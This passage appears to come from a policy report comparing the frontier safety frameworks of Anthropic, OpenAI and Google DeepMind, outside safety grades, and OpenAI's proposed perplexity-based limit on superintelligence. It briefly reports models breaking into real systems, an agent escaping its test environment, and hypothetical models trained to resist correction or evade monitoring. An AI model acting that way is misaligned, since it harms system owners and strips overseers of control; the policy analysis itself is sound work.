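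His complaint that the policy contains no real commitments is less convincing as a comparison with the old version, which Anthropic could also rewrite, and did. The old version still had one practical advantage, because outsiders could check whether a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, at least when the threshold was clear. Anthropic would have had to admit breaking its word or explain why it was changing the rule. Under the new version, if the company misses a goal on its roadmap, it only has to report a poor grade.

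Mowshowitz also wonders whether Anthropic avoided firm language to avoid breaking laws such as SB 53, which require companies to follow their published frameworks. Anthropic says it addresses those laws in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. That answers his specific question, but Anthropic has the same incentive to avoid firm commitments in that document.

The criticism has spread well beyond specialists. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, have signed a statement about the severe risks of Anthropic's AI development, published the day before the company's stock market launch in November. The Center for AI Safety led the statement and describes it in its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

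### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy with the versions OpenAI published in April 2025 and Google DeepMind published in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that bring the rules into play | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research |
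| What the company must show | A strong argument that the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who judges it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
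| What follows from failure | A delay, but only in the two situations above | No release; at the highest level, development needs safeguards too | No release |
| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic may go ahead | OpenAI may relax its requirements after saying so publicly | The company treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry |

The written policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind still require models to meet safety requirements before release, a condition that Anthropic has removed from its own policy. The difference may be smaller in practice, because each company judges its own compliance and each policy makes some allowance for competitors. OpenAI sets conditions on that allowance, including that relaxing its requirements must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

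OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 100 people would be far below that level but above California's threshold of 50, so a company could follow its own policy and still be accountable to the state.

The policies also differ over loss of control. Anthropic has a threshold for sabotage, which a model crosses when people rely on it heavily and it could plausibly take actions that make a later catastrophe much more likely. Google DeepMind has an exploratory approach to models that might reason well enough to undermine human control. OpenAI lists the undermining of safeguards as a research subject but sets no threshold that would trigger fixed requirements. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, which its models were using in all of the company's 2026 incidents.

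The evidence comes largely from tests that the companies choose. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes one common design, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 10 percent succeeded without the model and 12 percent with it, the model would have added little, but if 40 percent succeeded with it, the company would need strong safeguards. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people, not what it might do on its own initiative.

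### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes the best-known comparison of the companies, the AI Safety Index. The index covers six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gather public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then gives each company a letter grade in every domain, and the company's overall grade is the average of these.

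Seven experts graded nine companies for the latest edition, from July 2026. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six domains. The industry again did badly on existential safety. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reported the same two results. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the highest overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for existential safety.

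A company can therefore rank first despite performing poorly. Krishan reports that the panel that ranked Anthropic first also criticised its "questionable military engagements". The index compares companies with one another, so someone could accept its ranking and still agree with the signatories of November's statement, which concerns whether Anthropic's risks are acceptable at all.

The index mainly measures conduct. Companies get credit for publishing a framework, protecting whistleblowers and letting outsiders test their models. The current harms domain comes closer to measuring results because it includes safety benchmark scores, though these have the problems of all such scores. Good conduct should make good results more likely, but a company can have one without the other. The July edition appeared about three weeks before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems,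 so the grades could not reflect that disclosure. Disclosing the break-ins would probably improve a grade for sharing information, even though the break-ins are evidence of a serious failure.

Researchers could test whether the grades predict anything by comparing them with later results, such as how often each company's agents misbehave in the same outside test. With only nine companies, a clear answer would take several years.

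### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI has proposed a standard that would apply to all the leading companies. On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They present human control of the future as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

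Altman and Brockman think AI may need limits even if it is aligned. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They want the rules to be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

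It does suggest a measure, called perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)).

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, about 1.39 in this example. They also call this the pre-training loss, because it is the quantity that pre-training tries to reduce.

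In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly harness it. He expects more transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, using natural logarithms), though he doesn't know which ones.

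A common limit needs a common scale, but companies divide text into tokens differently. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. If another splits the same word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although both models gave the whole word the same probability. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are not hard. The companies would also have to use the same test text.

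### Kaplan's objections

Four days after Altman and Brockman's essay, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

Perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a model's ability. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using a combined capability score.

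| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit that allowed GPT-4 and models only slightly better on this measure would have allowed nearly all the progress made in that time. However, OpenAI's pre-training has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit might restrain today's models more than it would have restrained the earlier ones.

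Ivanov has estimated how much a limit would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, he finds that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If this held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. He isn't sure it would hold, particularly if companies responded to a limit by putting all their effort into other methods.

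Kaplan also objects that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was no weaker. This is another example of Goodhart's law, though an unusual one because the company would be trying to get a bad score. Manheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that a company could do it if it tried. An agreed test text would not be enough to solve this, so inspectors would also need to see how the company had trained the model.

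Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models learn by trial and reward, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Hubinger was also most worried about this kind of training. If they are right, a badly designed limit could make the next generation of models less capable but more dangerous.

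Kaplan would therefore track not only loss but also the overall ability of finished models, their ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests combining these measures with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait before using a newly trained frontier model to develop stronger ones. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

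Perplexity also measures capability rather than safety, and no adjustment can change that. In Carlsmith's terms, it helps to locate the capability frontier but not the safety range. Two companies could start from the same pretrained model and train one copy to accept correction and the other to resist it, and both models would have the same perplexity on record. A company could also stay below the limit and still release a model that attacks real systems, or exceed the limit with a model that people could control.

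Safety would have to be judged by the milestone that companies must reach before they pass a limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning, and Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Neither proposal yet includes a test that a company could fail. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. He would rather limit computing power or delay the use of new models, but somebody would still have to decide when to lift those restrictions.
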